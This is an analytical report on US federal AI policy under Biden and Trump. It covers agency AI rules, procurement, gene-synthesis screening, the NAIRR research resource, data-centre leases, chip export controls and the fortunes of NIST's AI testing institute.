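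An agency that was already complying might have changed nothing. But a noncompliant agency could keep using a risky system for a year without breaching OMB's new deadline, while the White House was urging agencies to adopt AI faster. For people affected by those systems, the delay may have mattered more than many of the changes in wording.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far agencies had complied by the deadline. Trump's OMB told agencies to document their safeguards and be ready to report them, either in the annual inventory or when OMB asked. It did not require them to publish the documents or a count of the systems that met the requirements. Agencies do have to publish summaries of their waivers, or state that they have none.

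A high-impact system that was still running after 3 April 2026 without a waiver should have met every safeguard, unless it was an exempt pilot. That is an inference from the rules and doesn't show that anyone checked. The reviewer who examines an impact assessment works for the same agency as the people who want to use the AI. Biden's arrangement had this weakness too, but from 2024 his OMB also asked agencies to include in their inventories details of each risky system's dangers and how they were managing them. When Friedler and Selbst wrote, it was unclear whether Trump's OMB would keep asking for those details.

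### Buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies, so the safeguards depend partly on contract terms. According to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), M-24-18 was meant to help agencies manage AI's risks and performance, keep the market competitive and organise their purchasing. OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) describes AI as posing "novel types of risk" that agencies should consider when they plan a purchase.

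In its purchasing memorandum, Biden's OMB told agencies to make sure that AI they bought for risky purposes met the safeguards in M-24-10, its memorandum on use. Trump's OMB told agencies to write compliance with the safeguards in its own use memorandum, M-25-21, into contracts for high-impact uses. A company selling a fraud model therefore had much the same reason to hand over test results under either president.

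The two memoranda on use also give much of the same advice on contracts. Both warn agencies against becoming dependent on one supplier or letting companies train commercial products on government data without permission. Trump's OMB dropped Biden's advice to consider data centres' carbon emissions, to check how a company had collected the face or fingerprint data used for its identification software, and to ask for red-teaming results on generative AI.

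In April 2025, Trump's OMB also told agencies to buy American and to use as much AI developed and produced in the United States as possible. The Diplomat credited Biden with going further than Trump on this point in its review of the AI Action Plan, but OMB had issued its instruction three months before the plan came out.

The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggle to fit all this guidance together with ordinary federal purchasing rules, and can find it hard to tell at what stage of a purchase to assess the risks. The Federation describes Trump's version as similar in parts but more flexible and more dependent on each agency's judgement.

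### The order on "woke AI"

Trump's Executive Order 14319 added a condition for vendors that Biden-era policy had no equivalent of. Under its principle of "truth-seeking", a language model that an agency buys should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", the model should not slant its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Trump's examples of slanted output included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers.

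Agencies must put the principles into new contracts. If a model violates them and the vendor does not fix it within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. Trump also told OMB to give vendors some latitude. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's standing instructions, design specifications or test results, and generally should not have to reveal its weights.

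OMB carried out the order in December 2025 with a further memorandum, M-26-04, which gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card (a summary of how a model works and how it performed in tests), along with a way for users to report bad answers. Biden's OMB had also recommended that agencies get model cards from vendors, so in practice an order about ideology has continued part of the Biden administration's approach to documentation.

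The two administrations differ more in purpose. Biden's OMB encouraged agencies to have generative AI tested for "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs", whereas Trump named diversity policy as a source of distortion in models. These aims can conflict. For example, a developer could defend training its model not to assume that judges are men as a matter of accuracy, but an official could object to it as DEI. Because the only dogma Trump named is one his opponents favour, vendors can reasonably guess that complaints are more likely to concern left-leaning outputs than right-leaning ones.

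The order has wider effects than most purchasing rules because companies usually sell agencies much the same model they sell everyone else. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate what private companies' models do, but a vendor that changes its model to keep a federal contract may change it for all its customers.

### The civil-rights objection and the administration's answer

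Friedler and Selbst worry most about the new wording on discrimination. The instruction to make "appropriate mitigations" lets officials stall while claiming they have done enough. If the government also stops treating disparate impact as illegal, the most common form of algorithmic discrimination could fall outside the rules.

Trump's officials answer that the safeguards are still there. In M-25-21, they tell agencies to speed up AI use "while maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy", and they kept civil rights officials on the boards that oversee AI in large agencies. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in a White House statement (2025) that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, mainly because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Trump objects to the disparate impact doctrine on constitutional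 grounds, holding that it leads to unequal treatment itself.

Barbaccia's argument is stronger for some of the cuts than for others. Testing a model separately on many demographic groups takes time and data, so an agency might adopt useful software sooner without it. But telling a claimant that AI helped decide a case requires little more than a sentence in a letter, at least where the agency already sends one.

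In the AI in Government Act, Congress told OMB to address bias in the government's use of AI, so Trump's officials could narrow the subject but not drop it. A later president could restore Biden's wording by replacing the memorandum, and the chief AI officers, inventories and impact assessments would still be in place.

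## Gene-synthesis screening, computing power and chip exports

The federal government attaches conditions to research grants, leases of public land, export licences and its agencies' software purchases. Analysts who found continuity between Biden and Trump often cited policies of this type. By late 2026, four of these policies had track records, which varied considerably.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

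Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from a genetic sequence the customer sends, then ship it. Anyone who used AI to design a dangerous virus would still have to obtain its DNA. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore treats these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to build a pathogen and having one.

Screening goes back at least to the health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), a notice meant to reduce the risk that people "with ill intent" would misuse the industry. Biden's policy also tied screening to research funding. On 29 April 2024 his science office, OSTP, released the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which his order had called for. It gave agencies that fund research 180 days to start requiring grant recipients to buy synthetic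 DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. OSTP later gave researchers a grace period until April 2025.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* lists what a supplier had to do. If a university laboratory ordered a 1,000-nucleotide strand, the process would have gone roughly as follows.

1. **Promise.** The supplier has already stated, publicly or to the customer and the funding agency, that it follows the framework.
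2. **Identity.** It checks who the customer is, as it does for every order.
3. **Sequence.** Its software looks at every run of 200 nucleotides in the strand (there are 801) and compares each with known genetic material. A run is a "sequence of concern" if its closest match comes from an organism or toxin on a federal control list, unless an identical run also occurs in something unregulated.
4. **Legitimacy.** If the software finds such a run, staff check that the customer works for a real institution with a reason to do this research, and ask whether anyone else will receive the DNA.
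5. **Reporting.** The supplier reports orders that look illegitimate and keeps records of its sales.

From 13 October 2026, suppliers were due to screen stretches of 50 nucleotides instead of 200. They would also have to check whether a customer had split a dangerous sequence across several orders, and try to detect harmful sequences that did not come from a listed organism.

The first step was the weak point, because the supplier's own statement was the only evidence that it carried out the other steps. Gammack, an executive at a DNA-synthesis company, complained in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and that a firm that skips it may win the order.

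#### Eighteen months of waiting

The framework survived the revocation of the Biden order, but on 5 May 2025, weeks after the grace period ended, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) posted a notice of this on its page about the framework, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

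Trump's advisers repeated the demand in the plan 11 weeks later and made it more specific. According to AGORA's copy of the text, they wanted every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. They asked the government to create ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". They also wanted OSTP to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

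In August 2026, the Wilson Center found neither a government-wide replacement nor a channel for sharing information. Observers also disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. ChinaTalk wrote that Trump had "nixed" Biden's framework, while the Wilson Center held that it still covered federal life-sciences grants. The Wilson Center seems formally right, since Trump had ordered the framework revised, not repealed.

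But a supplier has little reason to spend money on the next stage of a framework that the government has promised to replace. The guidance suppliers needed to apply the stricter stage had still not appeared by 2 October 2026, 11 days before that stage was due (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

#### The policy of November 2026

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, in a memorandum called NSTM-6. A week later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, wrote in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement was 15 months past Trump's own deadline. The new rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's laboratory.

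| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | The same, including subrecipients |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Its own statement | Certification, use of a screening tool that NIST has verified, and adversarial tests by NIST |
| Length of sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides or more |
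| Benchtop machines | Makers check buyers and build in screening | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Consequences | Compliance is a condition of funding | Immediate loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion, and exposure under the law against defrauding the government |

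One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which is the enforcement the plan called for. The policy features NTI lists do not include a system for suppliers to warn one another, so that recommendation may not have been carried out.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, says biosecurity experts gave the policy measured approval. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, though a determined person might still get round the length limit by using several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers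 to take old machines back but doesn't require it.

The largest gap is that buyers without federal funding, such as private laboratories, can still order from suppliers that screen nothing. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. Suppliers that serve customers both with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but only a law could require it.

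Congress has been considering mandatory gene-synthesis screening. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced in January 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to make all gene-synthesis providers screen their orders and customers. Cotton's partner on the bill is Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the House has its own bipartisan bill. Large suppliers support a rule for the whole market because it would stop less careful firms from undercutting them.

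Gene-synthesis screening is one of the few areas where Trump required more than Biden had. He ended AI developers' duty to report to the government, but he kept the screening requirement for grant recipients and added penalties. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum behind screening partly to industry support and to a rare agreement between the parties on national security. It probably also helped that Trump issued the new rules under his order on biological research rather than as AI policy, so nobody had to defend them as a remnant of Biden's AI order.

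The goal and the method, a condition on research grants, therefore both stayed the same, but the transition was slow. For 18 months, laboratories and suppliers worked under a framework that the government had said it would change. The new policy takes full effect only in October 2027, three and a half years after Biden's.

### Computing power for researchers

University scientists rarely have enough computing power to study models as large as those companies build. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to provide it. The Biden order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to start a pilot, and the foundation opened one in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners, which contributed computing time, data, models and software. A federal task force had estimated a year earlier that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot began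 without that money and relied heavily on its partners' contributions.

The AI Action Plan makes three recommendations that bear on NAIRR. The first two are for more contributions from technology companies and a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run the programme after the pilot. The third is new. Buying a large amount of computing power often requires a long contract with one of the biggest cloud providers, which few universities can afford. The plan therefore recommends that NIST, OSTP and the NAIRR pilot help to develop a financial market for computing like those for oil or wheat, with spot sales for immediate use and forward contracts that fix a price for later.

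NAIRR was still running a year later. By August 2026, it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across every state, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, according to the Wilson Center, which cites the foundation's own figures. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors had supplied resources, slightly more of each than at the start. The figures show that agencies and companies kept contributing after the president changed, but they do not separate teams that got access under Biden from those that came later, or show how much computing each team received.

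The Wilson Center found no federal spot or forward market for computing power. Nvidia and six financial institutions reached preliminary agreements in August 2026 to set up platforms that would finance computing equipment. Those platforms would help investors pay for data centres, which is a different problem from getting a professor a few hundred chips for a month.

The Diplomat wrote in July 2025 that NAIRR seemed to have escaped Trump's cuts to research "at least for now", and it has avoided them so far. NAIRR is the clearest case of continuity among the four policies, since the goal, programme, responsible agency and name all stayed the same. The danger to it comes from the National Science Foundation's budget, because the programme depends on donated computing but still needs staff to decide who gets it.

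### Data centres on federal land

In Executive Order 14141, Biden told the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites on their land where companies could build data centres for the most advanced models, and to lease the sites through a competition. He wanted the data centres running by the end of 2027.

When Trump replaced that order with Executive Order 14318, he kept the idea of using federal land and told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer suitable sites. The main difference is what developers must do in return.

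| | Executive Order 14141 (January 2025) | Executive Order 14318 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Leases on Defense and Energy sites | Sites from Interior, Energy and Defense; faster permits for large projects anywhere |
| Electricity | Developers add enough new clean power to match the data centre's needs | No clean-energy condition; faster permits extend to gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
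| Security | Developers meet security standards and evaluate the national-security implications of models built on the site | No equivalent conditions |
| Labour | High labour standards for construction | No equivalent conditions |
| Money | Developers pay the full cost | The Commerce Department may offer loans, grants or tax incentives |

Biden's and Trump's energy policies overlap more than their speeches suggest. Biden counted nuclear and geothermal power as clean, and Trump included both among the sources he wanted to speed up. A data centre powered by a new reactor could have qualified under either order, but one that burned gas without capturing the carbon could have qualified only under Trump's. Gas is the quicker choice for many developers. Biden's clean-power condition protected the climate and kept new data centres from taking power that other customers needed. Trump's officials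 could answer that it would have delayed construction while China was adding generating capacity much faster.

The plan partly fills the security gap that the order left. It recommends that the government keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the power and telecommunications systems that data centres depend on, and that the computers inside be American products. Biden's conditions also covered what companies did inside the data centres. Officials would have had a say in how a developer guarded its site, and would have had some information about the dangers of the models it trained there. The plan makes recommendations on both subjects elsewhere, but a developer does not have to accept any of them to get a lease.

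The Energy Department's work continued with little pause between the two policies. It named 16 possible sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, according to the Wilson Center, and chose four of them for a first round after the plan came out. For one of the four, the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the government picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data centre with its own power supply. The department went ahead despite Ball's doubts about the value of federal land.

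Two private projects, an expansion in Richmond and a technology campus in Ohio, have also entered FAST-41, a federal process that coordinates permits for large projects. The Wilson Center found no completed building or new electricity that it could credit to the plan by August 2026, and Amentum did not yet have a final lease. The Wilson Center blamed the general difficulty of building in America more than the administration.

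The Diplomat's case for continuity is right about the goal and the basic instrument of leasing public land to AI companies, but not about the conditions of the leases. Biden used the leases to bargain for cleaner power, better-paid work and more secure laboratories, whereas Trump mainly wanted the buildings finished.

### Chips for the rest of the world

Biden introduced export controls in October 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips from China, and tightened them a year later. In his last week in office, he added the AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to govern chip sales to nearly every other country as well.

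The Diffusion Rule let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips freely and barred sales to China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo. For most other countries, including India, Poland and the Gulf states, the Commerce Department capped purchases at 790 million points of total processing performance per country through the end of 2027. This score combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training large models, scores about 15,800, so each country could buy roughly 50,000 of them. Companies that met strict security rules could apply for more.

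Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind it. Trump replaced the caps with a programme to promote exports, created in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of American technology for foreign buyers, and the government helps with finance. By August 2026, the Wilson Center had counted 78 applications but no named winners and no published financing. At a summit that June, 35 countries signed an American statement on AI.

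The two presidents' policy tools differ more clearly here than in the other three areas, though both wanted other countries to use American technology on American terms.

### Chips for China

The plan reads as a continuation of Biden's policy towards China. Trump's advisers wrote that the United States must deny its adversaries advanced computing power, and AGORA's copy of the text shows how they proposed to do it:

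- explore the use of location features in chips to confirm that they are not in "countries of concern";
- have the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials to find where smugglers divert chips, and send more inspectors there;
- control the components of chip-making machines as well as the complete machines;
- press allies to adopt the same controls, and use tariffs or American rules on foreign-made goods if they refuse.

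Enforcement of the chip export controls was a problem. Just Security cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors into China in three months.

Trump's decisions on legal sales went the other way. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers so that it scored about 2,400 points, half of Biden's 4,800 limit. In April 2025 Trump's officials began to require a licence for it, a stricter policy than Biden's, but they reversed the decision about three months later, a week before the plan appeared. According to Just Security, Lutnick reasoned that it was better to keep rivals "addicted to the American technology stack" than to let them build their own. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

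The Diplomat did not think this changed much. It cited speculation that H20 supplies were limited and that Nvidia was simply clearing its stock, and it expected limits on sales of the best chips to continue. But on 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds.

The H200 scores about 15,800 points, more than three times Biden's limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that officials would review applications to export chips of that class case by case instead of refusing them by default. Under the new rules, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and sales of a given product to China can't exceed half of its US sales volume. Trump kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of the deal, so The Diplomat was right about the most advanced chips.

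Supporters of selling the H200 to China argue that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Huawei, which would then earn the money and experience to catch up with Nvidia. Opponents argue that Huawei cannot yet make enough good chips, so every H200 sold adds to what Chinese developers can do in the meantime. Just Security suspected another motive for selling in 2025. Trump wanted a visit to Beijing and access to Chinese rare earths, and seemed to be avoiding steps that might upset the trade talks.

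The sales also weaken the plan's idea of checking where chips are. Once some H200s are in China legally, finding one there is no longer enough to show that anyone has broken the law. Officials would also need to know which buyer it belongs to.

In August 2026 the Wilson Center judged that Trump had yet to make major revisions to Biden's controls on chips and chip-making equipment. This is fair for the equipment and the newest chips, but hard to accept for the H200. The goal of the controls changed more than the mechanism, since exporters still need a licence from the same bureau. Biden's officials refused licences to keep computing power out of China, while Trump's were willing to grant some in return for a share of the price. Comparing only the plan's wording with Biden's would not reveal this change.

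## What lets an AI testing body survive a change of president

In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing Biden's rule on worldwide chip sales. Three weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI testing institute at NIST, also created under Biden, and kept it open. He could have closed it almost as easily, because Congress had never passed a law to create it. Whether the institute could survive another change of president depends on the same four things as any function of a federal agency: its legal basis, its funding, its staff and leaders, and demand for its work from companies or other agencies.

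### What holds an agency function up

A president can end a function that rests on an executive order, a cabinet secretary can end one that rests on the department's general powers, and only Congress can end one that rests on a statute. Even under a statute, the agency usually has a lot of freedom in how it carries out the duty.

A statute that creates an office often authorises yearly spending, but the office gets no money until Congress appropriates it in another law. An office can therefore have a secure legal basis without any funding, or be funded without a statute, as the testing institute has been.

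An AI testing body can easily lose its staff. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists, some of whom need security clearances, and officials can end this work without closing the body by not replacing people who leave. The body also needs a director to negotiate with companies, get test results from other agencies and defend the budget.

Outside demand for a testing body's work matters most when new officials decide what to cut. Companies that want a single office to deal with and security agencies that rely on its results will object if the White House proposes to close it. An office with no outside users has only its own employees to defend it, and they are poorly placed to lobby.

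### How the instruments fared in 2025

The table applies the legal part of this to the main instruments of Biden's policy, along with one that he inherited from Trump.

| Instrument | Legal basis | What would end it | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reporting | Biden order, using the Defense Production Act | A president's signature | Trump revoked the order on 20 January |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | Commerce Department regulation | A new regulation | Commerce stopped enforcing it in May |
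| Testing institute | Commerce Department's general powers | The secretary's decision, or no money from Congress | Lutnick renamed it and rewrote its functions |
| Testing agreements | Voluntary agreements with developers | Withdrawal by either side | Stayed in place |
| NSM-25 on national security | Presidential memorandum | A later president's memorandum | Stayed in force until June 2026 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Congress could end the duty; NIST can rewrite the text | Trump's advisers asked for deletions; NIST left the text alone |
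| OMB's rules on agencies' AI | Acts of 2020 and 2022 | Congress could end the duty; OMB can rewrite the rules | OMB replaced both memoranda |
| Public inventories of agencies' AI | Trump's Executive Order 13960 of 2020, then the 2022 act | An act of Congress | OMB kept them |
| Gene-synthesis screening | OSTP framework, applied through grant conditions | A decision by OSTP | Trump ordered a replacement; the framework stayed in force meanwhile |
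| NAIRR pilot | National Science Foundation programme | The foundation's decision, or a loss of money or donors | Continued |

Trump's officials ended two instruments outright, developer reporting and the Diffusion Rule. These were the only two that put binding duties directly on AI and chip companies. The voluntary instruments all lasted the year in some form.

Statutes protected an agency's duty to issue AI guidance better than they protected the content of that guidance. Congress told NIST to write a risk framework and OMB to write rules for agencies, and both documents still exist. But Trump's advisers could ask NIST to delete subjects from the framework, and his OMB could drop the requirement that agencies tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

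Both statutes had already been through the handover from Trump to Biden. The National AI Initiative Act became law in January 2021, the last month of Trump's first term, as part of the annual defence bill. It also required the National Science Foundation to set up a task force on what became NAIRR, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Agencies acted on both instructions under Biden, so two programmes that analysts later described as Biden's came from a law passed in Trump's first term.

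The inventories, which Trump began by order in December 2020, may be the best example of how a policy becomes durable. Biden could have revoked the order but did not, and by the time Trump returned to office, the 2022 act had given the inventories a legal basis that no president could remove. Congress began to do the same for the testing institute in 2024, when the House Science Committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act to authorise a similar centre, but the bill never became law.

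A policy that a president can revoke may still last for years if nobody important objects to it. NSM-25 lasted more than a year beyond Trump's early review of Biden's security memoranda. After the plan came out, the National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for NAIRR, although Congress had not yet authorised that programme in law either.

### What the plan achieved without new laws

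The Wilson Center used public records to audit the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It judged 7 complete, 54 partly done and 9 in progress, and could not verify the other 33. Agencies had therefore made visible progress on 70 recommendations, or 68%.

An action counts as "complete" here if an agency produced the public document or decision the plan asked for. Most of the evidence consisted of guidance, requests for information, funding announcements and similar papers. The Wilson Center found much less evidence that agencies had trained workers, improved their purchasing or brought new buildings into use. Agencies may also have done some of the work labeled "not verifiable", since some of the security work may be secret.

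In July 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* warned that the plan would stay "aspirational" without funding, proper staffing and clear timelines, and that deep cuts across the government contradicted it. The prediction was too pessimistic about paperwork, which agencies produced in quantity, but about right for work that needs construction, appropriations or agreement between agencies.

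The Wilson Center counts the institute's model evaluations, along with NSPM-11 and a second memorandum on cloud security, as the strongest public evidence that agencies were carrying out the plan's national-security recommendations. A few specialists with some computing time can run one evaluation, but testing every important model year after year requires a budget and a stable staff, and the institute has had trouble with both.

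### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the institute for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Trump's advisers had recommended that the American institute lead or share in at least eight lines of work, from evaluating frontier models to writing standards for secure data centres.

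Testing AI is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. In the Spanish version of the story carried by América TeVé, he explains that older methods check the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. But an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to the right result, so testers have to go through every step it took.

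The AP also reports that staff have left the institute but does not say how many. The rest of NIST, which the institute relies on for standards work, also lost staff and funding in 2025, so the institute has probably been hurt more than its own departures would suggest.

CAISI's directors did not last long. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and was out after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The AP says the government fired him. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February because it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

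If a past job at Anthropic rules someone out, the institute will struggle to follow the plan's recommendation that agencies recruit leading AI researchers. Only a few companies build frontier models, and many of the people who know how to test them have worked at one. The White House could reply that an examiner should not come from a company the institute examines, especially one in a dispute with the government. That is a reasonable conflict-of-interest rule, but officials would have to apply it to former employees of every developer.

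Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term and later spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that runs federal research centres. He resigned in July, after three months. *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* (NDTV) reported that the administration gave no reason, while *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a department official described the appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the institute and was considering candidates for the permanent post, which was still empty in November.

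The testers kept working without a permanent director. Their assessment of Kimi K3, written with the British institute, came out three days after the news of Fall's resignation. The vacancy may have reduced the US institute's influence, though. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme that coordinates reports of software weaknesses across agencies. NDTV noted that the Commerce Department was taking part but the US institute was not, although it tests how well AI models find such weaknesses.

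### Bills to give the institute a statute

At the House hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for writing the institute into law. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him as calling it "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed and said that making the institute permanent was an important part of the administration's AI agenda.

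Obernolte and Kratsios wanted slightly different things from the institute. Obernolte valued its evaluations as tools for the regulators of particular industries. Kratsios wanted it to "focus on what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards. A law that satisfied Kratsios could make the institute permanent but leave it little room to test models.

| Bill | What it would do for the institute | Status |
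|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Put it into law and have NIST develop red-teaming and tools to detect AI-generated content | A 2024 version cleared committee by voice vote; four senators, two from each party, reintroduced it on 26 February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Put it into law with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 | Published on 4 June 2026; its authors then split it into 11 bills |
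| Obernolte's separate House bill | Put it into law with $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | Cleared the House Science Committee unanimously in June 2026; no floor vote by mid-September |

MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes the Senate bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the House draft, which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Under the House draft, the institute would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate AI systems and monitor the technology's progress, much as it does now.

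The main question left open in committee was how much money the institute should get. Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the institute needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure. Even $20 million would double the institute's current budget, but only if Congress appropriated the money.

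The committee supported the institute's bill unanimously, but the bill could still fail because of a dispute over state laws such as California's. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces of the draft package into one bill for a floor vote in December. The package would also override state laws on how developers build AI models. This provision, which would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, drew the most opposition.

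The November 2026 elections made the timing worse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported incoming Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and of 56 to 44 in the Senate. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Obernolte still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then would lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

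Meanwhile Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the part of the package that covers developers of the most powerful models, and might go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand safety incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

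A Democratic Congress has little reason to oppose an institute that Biden's officials founded, but it may want to attach duties that Trump would veto, and 56 senators are too few to override him. A short provision on the institute might pass as part of the annual defence bill, as the 2020 act did. Lawmakers tried the same route with chip export limits in November 2026.

A statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing the institute, but it would not by itself get a director appointed or make the staff publish anything. The history of NIST's risk framework suggests that the White House could still influence what the institute's work covers.

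### Why the institute survived 2025

National security, the usual explanation, only partly explains why the institute's testing survived. Lutnick kept the tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, while officials cut or neglected much of the work they could not describe as national security, such as work on bias and false information. But developer reporting also concerned weapons and cyberattacks, and Trump revoked it. When he replaced NSM-25 in 2026, he also withdrew the public instruction to test commercial models for nuclear risk. Unlike those two measures, the institute's testing rested on agreements that companies had chosen to sign.

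Industry support seems to help the institute survive. Developers get a single office to deal with and, through it, access to officials who know things about weapons and foreign hackers that no company knows. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the AP. Companies don't usually want their examiners to be better funded, but the request is easier to understand because testing is voluntary.

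Companies may come to need the institute less. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have promoted independent evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an industry-led body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, told the AP that the mission of government evaluators becomes unclear if the largest companies set up their own systems or hire outside testers. The institute can probably best justify its role through classified testing, which a private firm cannot easily do.

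Alarm about new capabilities helped the institute survive 2025 only through DeepSeek, whose success gave the institute a task that suited the new president, testing Chinese models. The shock over Mythos came the following spring, too late to explain that survival. It better explains 2026, when three more developers signed agreements, Trump signed an order on government testing, and a Republican proposed raising the institute's budget tenfold.

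But alarm also brought in more powerful agencies. Trump gave the final decision on covered models to the NSA's director, and Gold Eagle went ahead without the institute. The White House removed Burns the same spring. A frightening model makes the government more likely to keep testing AI, but perhaps less likely to put a small Commerce Department office in charge of it.

The institute may also have survived partly because it was cheap, imposed no requirements, and already had agreements with two leading companies. Lutnick could announce a break with Biden at almost no cost by renaming it, whereas closing it would have saved very little and left the government without testers.

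One handover is not enough evidence to separate these explanations properly. It was still a fairly hard test of whether the body could survive, because Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office.

### Survival without independence

Critics can accept that the institute survived and still object that the public gets much less from it. The AP compares the institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the measurements and sets national safety standards. The institute never had the power to set binding standards, and during 2026 it also stopped publishing results.

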